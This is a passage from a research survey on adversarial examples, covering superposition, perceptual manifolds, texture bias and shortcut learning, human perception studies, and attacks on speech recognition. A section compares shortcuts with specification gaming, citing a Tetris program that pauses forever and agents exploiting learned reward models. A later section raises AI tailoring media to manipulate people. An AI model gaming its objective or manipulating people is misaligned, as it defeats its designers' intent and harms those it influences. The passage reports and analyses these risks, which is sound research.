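Casper objected that Elhage and colleagues had shown only a correlation between superposition and vulnerability to attack. A network that has to learn more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use. He also expected narrow layers to need more superposition, yet Huang and others had found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. A commenter replied that a deep, narrow network with the same number of neurons and features should have about the same amount of superposition. Casper answered that a narrow layer must still carry more information per neuron. The commenter also argued that superposition explains how adversarial examples could be bugs and still be very common, even in larger models.

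Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tried to establish whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability or is only correlated with it. Their artificial networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden values and then reconstructed them. Such a network can overlap features more when most of them are absent from most inputs, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, training the networks adversarially reduced superposition.

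In a real network, ResNet18, they could test only the second direction, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition there. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's values from a small number of features and should do worse when many features overlap. The autoencoders did better on networks with more adversarial training. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary images (351 against 126), which fits an attack that works through many small interferences.

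These results don't fully answer Casper. The artificial networks always had 20 hidden values, so those with less superposition also represented fewer features, and either change could have made them more robust. In ResNet18, adversarial training may have removed non-robust features first and reduced superposition as a side effect. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot tell how much superposition contributes in real models. They also found that some networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

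Stevinson and colleagues studied how networks arrange their features. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could recompute that answer after every attack, so they knew whether the input's correct class had changed. The perturbations found by PGD closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 is a perfect match. In a linear network this match is close to a mathematical necessity, so the results on transfer are more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements became more alike. Correlations in the data shape the arrangement, so networks trained on similar data can share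 an interference pattern even if the pattern itself has no predictive value.

The same group found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, but mostly in networks with an artificially narrow layer before the output. In one case, that layer had 20 values for 100 classes. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that superposition could even explain the mislabeled pictures, because an attack that works by interference still combines features that are useful to the network.

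### How much of image space a class fills

The most recent explanation starts from the set of all inputs that a network classifies as a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call this set the network's perceptual manifold. (Fort also wrote the 2024 essay comparing adversarial examples with misaligned values.) In most of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the manifold contains every possible image that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the confidence passes that threshold.

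They estimate the number of dimensions mainly from how the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

This measure of dimension equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10 images varies equally in every direction. For a standard network with 94.8% accuracy and no robust accuracy, it was about 3,060. For natural images of a class, it is about 10. The summary figure of about 20 comes from a second method, based on distances between neighboring samples, which puts the network's set at 500 or more. The gap is large by either method, and it also appears in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. There, the set of images for a string of gibberish was about as high-dimensional as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

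Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of image space, so every picture must lie close to it. A picture of a dog would then always be near one the network confidently calls a cat. In a simplified model that treats the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rises from low to full. But a perturbation budget of 8/255 permits a squared distance of only about 3, so dimension alone doesn't put the ellipsoid within an attacker's reach.

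They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, none of them trained to reduce dimension. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random images. The participation ratio was still about 250 in the most robust networks. Most samples from all these networks look like noise to a person, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer for classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

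This is a correlation, however, and some of it may come from how they drew the samples. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the resulting "cats" are still almost pure noise and therefore vary in nearly every direction. The high dimension would then result from how easily the network changes its answer, rather than cause it. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed that distances measured from real photographs follow those measured from noise, but nobody has yet changed the dimension directly to test its effect on robustness. Their examples also include a network with 43% robust accuracy whose set for "frog" had a ratio of 3,016, nearly as high as in the standard network. Some robustness is evidently possible without a large reduction in dimension, though a great deal of it may require one.

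The comparison with people is also somewhat indirect. The figure of 10 or 20 describes the photographs in a dataset, and people would recognize many noisy or distorted cats that no dataset contains. Still, the network confidently calls pure noise a cat, which no person would do.

### What the explanations imply for the two readings

Bugs caused by overfitting or a sharp loss support the view that adversarial examples are a narrow defect, because better training can remove them. These bugs seem to be a small part of the problem at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use, at least for ordinary networks under standard attacks.

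Non-robust features support the general-misalignment reading, since training for accuracy rewards a model for using them. According to Li and colleagues' results, these features depend on the training method as well as the data, but that doesn't make the fault any narrower. If each training method has its own shortcuts, changing the method may only replace one set with another. Training on several objectives at once might still remove some of them, as Li and colleagues hope, provided the shortcuts differ enough.

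Superposition is harder to assign to either side. It is a general fault, since language models also represent far more features than they have dimensions, and it may last, because a network without it would have less capacity. But the general-misalignment reading claims that networks fail to learn the intended concept, and a network could learn exactly the right concept of a cat and still misclassify a picture of one because of interference between features. The distinction matters less to someone worried about optimization, since a search that raises a learned score through interference does as much harm as one that exploits a wrong concept.

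Salvatore and colleagues come closest to expressing the general-misalignment reading in measurable terms. They call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment and warn that good behavior on all possible inputs may be even harder to achieve when human values are at stake. Their measurements strongly support the claim that image networks accept a vast range of inputs that people would reject. They give weaker support to the claim that this is why small perturbations succeed, and they don't yet cover models that judge something other than pictures.

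## Shortcut learning and texture bias

Non-robust features are too faint for people to see, but networks also rely on visible patterns that people treat as secondary, such as the texture of an object's surface. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One picture has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. People see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 labeled it an Indian elephant.

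### Shape against texture

The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the textures of another. They started only from pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, which rules out the possibility that a network missed the cat because it couldn't recognize cats. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or car, under instructions that favored neither shape nor texture.

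Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It leaves out answers that match neither, which were common because style transfer made many of the pictures hard for anyone to recognize.

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
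| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures | 81% | 19% |

The last row comes from an experiment on the cause of the texture bias. Texture may be enough to predict ImageNet's labels. A network given only 9-by-9-pixel patches, without their arrangement, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network trained on these pictures scored only 10.0% on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0%, and its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% after training on the original pictures. The architecture was the same, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training pictures.

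The stylized network also handled most kinds of distortion better, including noise and contrast changes that were not in its training data, but shape bias may not be the reason. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage, the ordinary network had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. The network trained only on stylized pictures scored 77.3, doing better on noise but much worse on some blurs and on JPEG compression. A network trained on both kinds of picture scored 69.3, so the variety of the training pictures may matter more than shape bias. None of these tests used an adversarial attack.

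### What a shortcut is

Texture bias is one example of a wider pattern that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) called shortcut learning. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Its simplest example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The table shows how four decision rules would perform.

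| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures with the same layout | Pictures with a different layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorize each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by location (the shortcut) | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape (the intended rule) | Works | Works | Works |

Ordinary testing uses new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, so it can detect memorization but cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule. The network in this example learned to classify pictures by location. Nothing in the data indicated that its designers cared about shape, since both rules fit every picture equally well. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

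Which shortcut a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network could not have used location here, because of how it processes images. The training data, loss and optimization method also matter. The usual classification loss, for instance, drives little further learning once a network has found a simple predictor.

Geirhos and colleagues collected examples of shortcuts from many fields. Networks that recognize cows on grass fail to recognize them on a beach. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. The language model BERT did better than chance at choosing between arguments by relying on words such as "not". Rats that appeared to tell colors apart in a maze were smelling the paint. If adversarial examples belong with these cases,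 they are not specific to vision or to neural networks.

The group also doubted that bigger datasets would remove shortcuts, because large ones contain systematic biases too. But the stylized pictures show that people can remove a particular shortcut once they have identified it. That supports the weaker sense of "removable", in which each fault needs its own remedy.

Geirhos and colleagues say only that adversarial examples are "at least partly" a result of shortcut learning, and they are right to be cautious. A non-robust feature fits the definition of a shortcut because it predicts the labels of new photographs but fails when someone alters them. The perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool a single network do not fit this definition, because a network trained on them learned nothing useful about new photographs.

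### The worst case of a familiar problem

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument in one of the six *Distill* comments on the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They considered the MIT result a special case of what researchers on distribution shift already accepted, that models fail in new conditions because they rely on superficial correlations in their training data. Ordinary shifts such as fog do not depend on the model, and researchers measure how often it fails under them on average. An attacker instead searches for the change that does the most harm. On this view, any model that fails under ordinary shifts will have errors for an attacker to find.

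The Fourier transform splits a picture into waves of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and color, and high frequencies carry fine detail. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) filtered out some frequencies to make sets of pictures that showed the same objects but had different surface statistics. Networks trained on one set sometimes did much worse on another, with a gap of up to 28%.

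In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) filtered ImageNet pictures much more aggressively, removing so much low-frequency content that the pictures looked almost uniformly gray. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still classified more than 50% of them correctly, using detail that the researchers had to amplify before anyone could see it. When the researchers kept only the lowest frequencies, which left simple blobs of color, accuracy was still above 30%. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also links the use of high frequencies to how these networks generalize, which can seem strange to people.

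Wallace objected that an earlier network had matched the pictures to the labels in the MIT experiments. That objection does not apply to the gray pictures, which kept their original labels and whose patterns were already in the photographs. The gray pictures therefore show that photographs naturally contain useful patterns that people can hardly see, but not that these particular patterns cause adversarial examples.

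Removing high frequencies does not make a network robust. Yin and colleagues added noise at one frequency at a time and found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker restricted to low frequencies should therefore still find errors easily. This explains why JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defense because of its effect on fine detail, does not work against strong attacks. Adding a single strong wave pattern to ImageNet pictures, with no search for each picture, could also push accuracy below 10%, although people could still recognize the objects.

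### What adversarial training makes worse

Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on high frequencies and increases its reliance on low ones. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies, so they do more harm to an adversarially trained network. In the densest fog, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.6% to 44.2%. (Gilmer and Hendrycks mistakenly gave the figures for severe loss of contrast as those for fog.)

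Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that adversarially trained networks are only biased towards different superficial statistics, rather than really robust. Whether this makes them worse overall depends on how the results are combined. Across the 15 kinds of damage that Yin and colleagues tested, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%. But they also divided the adversarially trained network's error on each kind of damage by the ordinary network's error and averaged the ratios. By this measure, the adversarially trained network was 8% worse. The two measures differ because of kinds of damage that the ordinary network handles well. When the researchers changed the brightness, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13%, which lowers accuracy by only eight points but gives a ratio of about 2.6.

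Frequency does not fully explain these trade-offs. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting this to improve accuracy in fog, but accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, raised average accuracy to 86% and improved results on every kind of damage except one. Its developers had tuned it for accuracy on unaltered pictures, so ordinary progress can at least reduce vulnerability to common shifts.

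Engstrom and colleagues agreed with most of the *Distill* comment and welcomed the frequency results. They disputed only that the field had already accepted the principle. In their experience, most researchers treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have, and did not consider that the features sensitive to noise might help the model. Shah, the newsletter writer who summarized the exchange, preferred to call the correlations "fragile" rather than superficial, because they hold in new data of the same kind.

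### The comparison with specification gaming

Adversarial training can itself produce a shortcut. A network can resist small changes to MNIST digits by treating every pixel as either black or white, because a small shift in a dark pixel then has no effect. According to Ford and colleagues, the MNIST network that Mądry's group trained seems to do this. It met the training objective, but it classified only 27.5% of digits correctly under pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. An ordinary network classified 81.4% correctly under the same noise.

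This looks a lot like specification gaming, and Geirhos and colleagues made the comparison in their article on shortcuts. They cited a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. In both cases, the system meets the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend, so a high score is weak evidence of the ability it was supposed to measure.

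A Tetris program that pauses forever never loses, so it scores well while doing nothing useful. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them loses accuracy when it is tested on pictures of cows on beaches. The classifier's designers chose a reasonable measure but applied it to too narrow a set of pictures, whereas the Tetris designers chose a bad measure. More varied pictures with correct labels would reveal the classifier's mistake, but in more games of Tetris the same scoring rule would only reward pausing again.

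Unlike an agent, a classifier also does not act to raise its score. Training adjusts its parameters to fit a fixed set of pictures, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. Because an agent's actions affect what it encounters next, it can reach situations in which its reward is wrong and stay there. It can do this without understanding its reward or wanting anything. The Tetris program may have first paused by accident and then kept doing so because training rewarded it.

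Shortcuts also cause failures without an adversary. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows may miss a cow on a beach. Such failures are good evidence that models learn unintended rules, but they provide little evidence about what would happen under a strong search for inputs that exploit those rules. The link to specification gaming is much closer when a learned model supplies the score that an agent is trying to raise, because the agent can then exploit that model's shortcuts.

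Some cases are hard to classify. Geirhos and colleagues also described a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Using gender this way is a shortcut if the goal was to find good candidates. But if the past decisions favored men, the training labels were also wrong, and a model that predicted them perfectly would still have been unfair.

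### Whether less texture bias means fewer adversarial examples

If reliance on texture caused adversarial vulnerability, networks with a more human shape bias should be much harder to fool. Researchers have raised shape bias considerably. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that ViT-22B came closer to human perception on shape and texture than any earlier model. A participant in an online discussion of adversarial examples quoted its shape bias as 87%, against 96% for people, and asked whether this came from scale or from deliberate work on the benchmark. Scale alone does not guarantee a higher shape bias, since *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that it fell significantly between the 5-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of the image model CLIP, even though accuracy improved.

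Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They trained networks on pictures that imitate human vision from birth to age 25, starting with blurred, low-contrast, weakly colored images that gradually become clear. They then tested every network on sharp pictures. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, the strongest version of this training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version raised it to 70% and also increased accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%.

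Lu and colleagues report that their networks were also more resilient to adversarial attacks. This is some evidence that shape bias and resilience go together, although a network can become more resilient and still be vulnerable. The experiment also doesn't isolate shape bias as the cause, because the training changed the blur, contrast and color of what the network saw all at once. In a separate comparison, training in which only contrast developed raised shape bias to 73%, while training in which only sharpness developed raised it only to 41%. Either change could affect robustness without acting through shape bias.

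Researchers have also asked whether networks that resist attacks rely more on shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports different results on two tests. On the style-transfer pictures from 2018, adversarially trained networks chose shape significantly more often than ordinary ones (p = 0.00005), and the increase was larger than for networks whose training specifically promoted shape. On a redesigned benchmark, the difference was not significant (p = 0.489). The second result casts doubt on the style-transfer test, though it doesn't prove there is no effect. Adversarial training may make fine texture less useful to a network, which would lower the number of texture answers without making the network better at recognizing shapes.

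A different test by Lu and colleagues supports this doubt. It uses scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape, which people find easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of cases. One trained on stylized pictures named it in only 14.3%, although such networks have some of the highest shape-bias scores. With the strongest version of the developmental training, accuracy reached 36.2%. A network can evidently classify by shape rather than texture when the two conflict and still be poor at recognizing shape.

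Networks have adversarial examples even when their training data has little or no texture, which is another, simpler reason to doubt that texture bias is the main cause. Handwritten digits have clear shapes but almost no texture, and the points on Gilmer's spheres have none. Adversarial training made a network less sensitive to fine detail, but Yin and colleagues could still attack it, with perturbations that had shifted towards low frequencies. Texture is one thing an attacker can exploit, but a network that used only shape would still have to work out the shape from pixels, and an attacker could interfere with that step.

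## Whether human perception has the same weakness

If people have adversarial examples too, the weakness is not unique to machines, and it doesn't prove that a mind lacks the intended concept. Someone who mistakes a spider for a snake at a glance still knows what a spider is. If people don't have them, brains have a robustness that ordinary networks lack, and that difference needs an explanation.

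Discussions of this question often conflate three claims. The first is that some small change to a picture can fool a person. The second is that the changes that fool networks also fool people. The third and strongest is that people are fooled by changes as small as those that fool an ordinary network. The evidence supports a version of the first two claims, but most of it goes against the third.

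Researchers cannot run PGD on a human brain, so in all the experiments on people they attack a network and show people the resulting images. This tests whether the attack transfers from the network to people, so a failed attack may only mean that the network was a poor stand-in for the person.

### A glimpse of a picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network a first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbations could change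 each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which was enough for people to notice.

Visible noise might cause errors just by degrading the picture, so as a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks reserved for testing on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, but the difference was much smaller. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same trials and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

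In another test, neither answer was right. Participants might see an airplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The limit on the alteration was slightly higher, at 40/255, and participants chose the class the attacker had targeted more than half the time. Poor picture quality can't explain this, because it wouldn't favor one wrong answer over the other.

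The attacks generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. The brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may make people more robust. Or those connections may make people so different from the networks that these attacks don't transfer, in which case other attacks could still fool people.

### As much time as they like

Some early work with longer viewing tested whether people could predict how a machine would label adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that they often could, even for some images that resembled television static. But people can guess a machine's answer without believing it, so this doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) then reported in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement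 between people and machines was weak, and that it fell nearly to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as color.

Veerabadran and colleagues designed a more sensitive test. They showed people two copies of one picture, such as an omelet, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. Participants could look for as long as they liked before choosing the more catlike copy. In other blocks of trials, they chose the copy that looked more like the other class. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy would not produce the right answer to both questions.

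When perturbations were limited to 2/255, participants gave the answer the attack was meant to produce on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations gave it on 85.3%. The human bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger perturbations. Yet participants made few errors when classifying single pictures, even at 16/255, so the attack could make one omelet seem slightly more catlike than another without really fooling people.

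The researchers think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. At least some non-robust features seem to affect human perception, although they have been described as patterns that people cannot see. The visible object nearly always has a stronger effect.

### Attacks on robust networks

Pictures altered by attacking a network that has had adversarial training have much larger effects on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people such pictures for 200 milliseconds, without the flashes of noise, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The largest change allowed in the main comparisons was 30 in the Euclidean norm, which, spread evenly, changes each color value by about 20/255. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and random noise of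 size 30 doesn't affect what people see.

Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Those from a robust version made people stop choosing the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on perturbation size, had no effect. The disruption was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on very brief viewing.

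However, these pictures are not clearly adversarial examples. If the altered dog now looks like a bird to people, a network that labels it "bird" matches their judgment. Gaziv and colleagues showed that pictures people put in different categories can differ surprisingly little, and that a robust network can help find such pictures.

The problem also affects a standard robustness test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong. Three members of the research team then classified those attacked pictures and were right only about 64% of the time, though they did much better on the unaltered versions. The team judged that 727 of the attacked pictures were no longer recognizable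 as their labeled class. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network.

If people classified all the remaining pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%. This figure is imprecise because it relies on only three raters, all from the team. But some of the pictures that the benchmark counts as network errors evidently no longer show what they originally did, so a network would have to disagree with people to reach 100% robust accuracy.

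### How small a change is enough

Gaziv and colleagues estimate that disrupting people takes a perturbation about twice as large as one that disrupts a robust network to the same degree. The gap between people and ordinary networks is much wider. The panda perturbation, at 0.007 per color value, has a Euclidean size of at most about 2.7 in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, less than a tenth of the budget that often changed people's answers. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget misleads people on some pictures but makes an ordinary network get almost every picture wrong.

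People also do well on some attacks that are easy to see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified pictures overlaid with a geometric pattern that the researchers chose for its success against networks. The participants' accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level.

All of this could still underestimate human vulnerability, because the attacks were designed for networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognizing objects. Each day, they:

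1. attacked a network that modeled these sites;
2. showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each;
3. used the recorded responses to improve the model for the next day's attack.

They tested Euclidean budgets from 1 to 10. A change of size 1 is smaller than turning a single black pixel white, and people who tried to detect it were right 51% of the time, about chance. The change still altered the neural responses, and the effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days. A budget slightly above 2.5 on average made a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favorite. At 10, the responses exceeded those to the site's favorite pictures.

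The monkey's neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The monkey's neurons could be more sensitive than measured, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model.

This compares individual units, not how a monkey and a network would classify the picture. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the category that the site responded to most strongly. Guo and colleagues saw two ways to reconcile sensitive neurons with apparently robust perception. Primate recognition may seem more robust than it is because nobody has attacked it well enough, or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons when it combines their signals.

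Other factors may also protect people. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that random variation like that of biological neurons makes artificial networks less vulnerable, with a trade-off against accuracy on unaltered inputs. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest richer experience, the many tasks that vision serves, knowledge of three-dimensional objects, and feedback connections. They cite evidence that artificial versions of each can improve robustness, which gives some support to the view that the fault can be removed. None of these studies shows which factors account for the human advantage.

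### Robust in different ways

A network could be as robust as a person and still draw the lines between categories in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences using images that did not have to stay close to real photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, where one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two answers.

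The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The networks' low scores are partly a result of the test's design. Whenever a person agreed with one network in a pair, they disagreed with the other, so the four scores had to average about 50% and could not all be high. One network could still have scored far above the others, but none did.

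A better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance about pictures so far from real photographs.

Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't run the same search against an individual person. Each person may have their own weak points, which pictures designed for networks would not reveal.

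### From vision to values

People in online discussions of AI safety have drawn opposite conclusions about human values from the monkey experiment. The hopeful argument is that the cortex has a similar structure throughout the brain, which suggests that a person's concept of "good" is about as robust as their concept of "dog". Adversarially trained networks already seem to match monkey neurons on visual concepts, so a machine could perhaps learn a concept of "good" as robust as ours. Davis was cautiously optimistic in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, largely because of the work of Gaziv and colleagues.

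Similar structure is weak evidence of similar robustness. Guo and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s had the same architecture, but their units differed more than tenfold in sensitivity. A machine's concept of "good" could also be very stable and still differ from ours, as the robust networks' categories do.

The pessimistic argument is that human values may also fail under a targeted search. If an optimizer can make a neuron respond more strongly than it does to any natural picture, it might also arrange a person's surroundings so that they seem extremely virtuous to that person and nobody else. A machine that copied this person's judgments perfectly would copy the weakness too. One suggestion was to optimize for the median response of a hundred people, so that individual quirks cancel out. That might help with weaknesses peculiar to one person, but Gaziv and colleagues'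 pictures affected many people in the same way, so some weaknesses are shared.

Others replied that people can reason slowly and notice when a quick judgment is suspect, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which humans evolved. The counterargument was that reasoning may have its own adversarial examples, such as very persuasive but wrong arguments. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that people can already exploit such weaknesses in one another, and a more powerful search might find better ways to exploit them. The picture experiments don't test either argument.

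Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the 2018 and 2023 studies of human choices, argued in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023) that the results should make us worry more about AI systems that tailor video, sound and text to manipulate a particular person. A bias of two or three percentage points in which picture looks more like a cat is weak evidence that AI could manipulate people this way. But it does show that a search run entirely on machines can find influences that people would dismiss as noise, and an automated system could apply even a weak influence to a very large number of people.

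## Adversarial examples outside image classification

Biggio and colleagues fooled PDF malware detectors, an early sign that adversarial examples are not just a defect of machine vision, but those detectors were fairly simple models that counted keywords. Since 2017, researchers have looked for adversarial examples in neural networks that transcribe speech, answer questions about a text, control robots and play the board game Go.

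### Errors without invisible changes

With photographs, limiting the perturbation to a small size makes it likely that a person would give the same answer before and after the change. Text has no equivalent limit, because every changed word is visible and a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) therefore required instead that a person still judge the original answer to be correct, and that the altered text be close to the original in some sense. The first requirement matters more, because without it there is no reason to call the model's answer an error.

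In a game, an attacker may have no original input to stay close to. In *Adversarial Policies*, a study of simulated robots, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used Goodfellow's looser definition, which counts any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. That definition is too loose on its own, because every good player tries to make the opponent err. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a more specific pattern, in which the adversary beats the program, the program beats ordinary players, and those ordinary players beat the adversary. An adversary that fits this pattern can't be winning through general skill, so it must be exploiting a weakness of that program.

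### Speech

Speech is the closest case to images, because a recording is also a long list of numbers, here 16,000 per second, and an attacker can adjust each one slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, which transcribes speech with a recurrent network, a type that processes its input step by step. They took 100 recordings and picked ten wrong transcriptions for each at random. In all 1,000 cases, they found a perturbation that made the network output exactly the chosen phrase. The average perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording. They measured both at their loudest point, so this corresponds to a largest change of about

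10^(−31/20) ≈ 2.8%

of the recording's peak. By coincidence, that is close to the 3% of the color range that a budget of 8/255 allows in a picture. Carlini and Wagner could also make classical music transcribe as speech, and they could make the network transcribe a spoken sentence as silence.

Researchers who developed earlier targeted attacks on speech recognition called their perturbations nearly inaudible, but Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) reported in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily hear them. Qin's group hid its own perturbations behind louder parts of the recording, and a study with human listeners found them effectively imperceptible. The altered recordings still made the system transcribe the chosen sentence every time.

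The speech results fit less well with Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. FGSM's single step could make DeepSpeech mis-transcribe a phrase but not output a chosen one. The loss fell at first, then leveled off well short of the target. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the many nonlinear steps between the sound and the text. Speech models evidently have adversarial examples that a linear approximation is too crude to find.

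### Text

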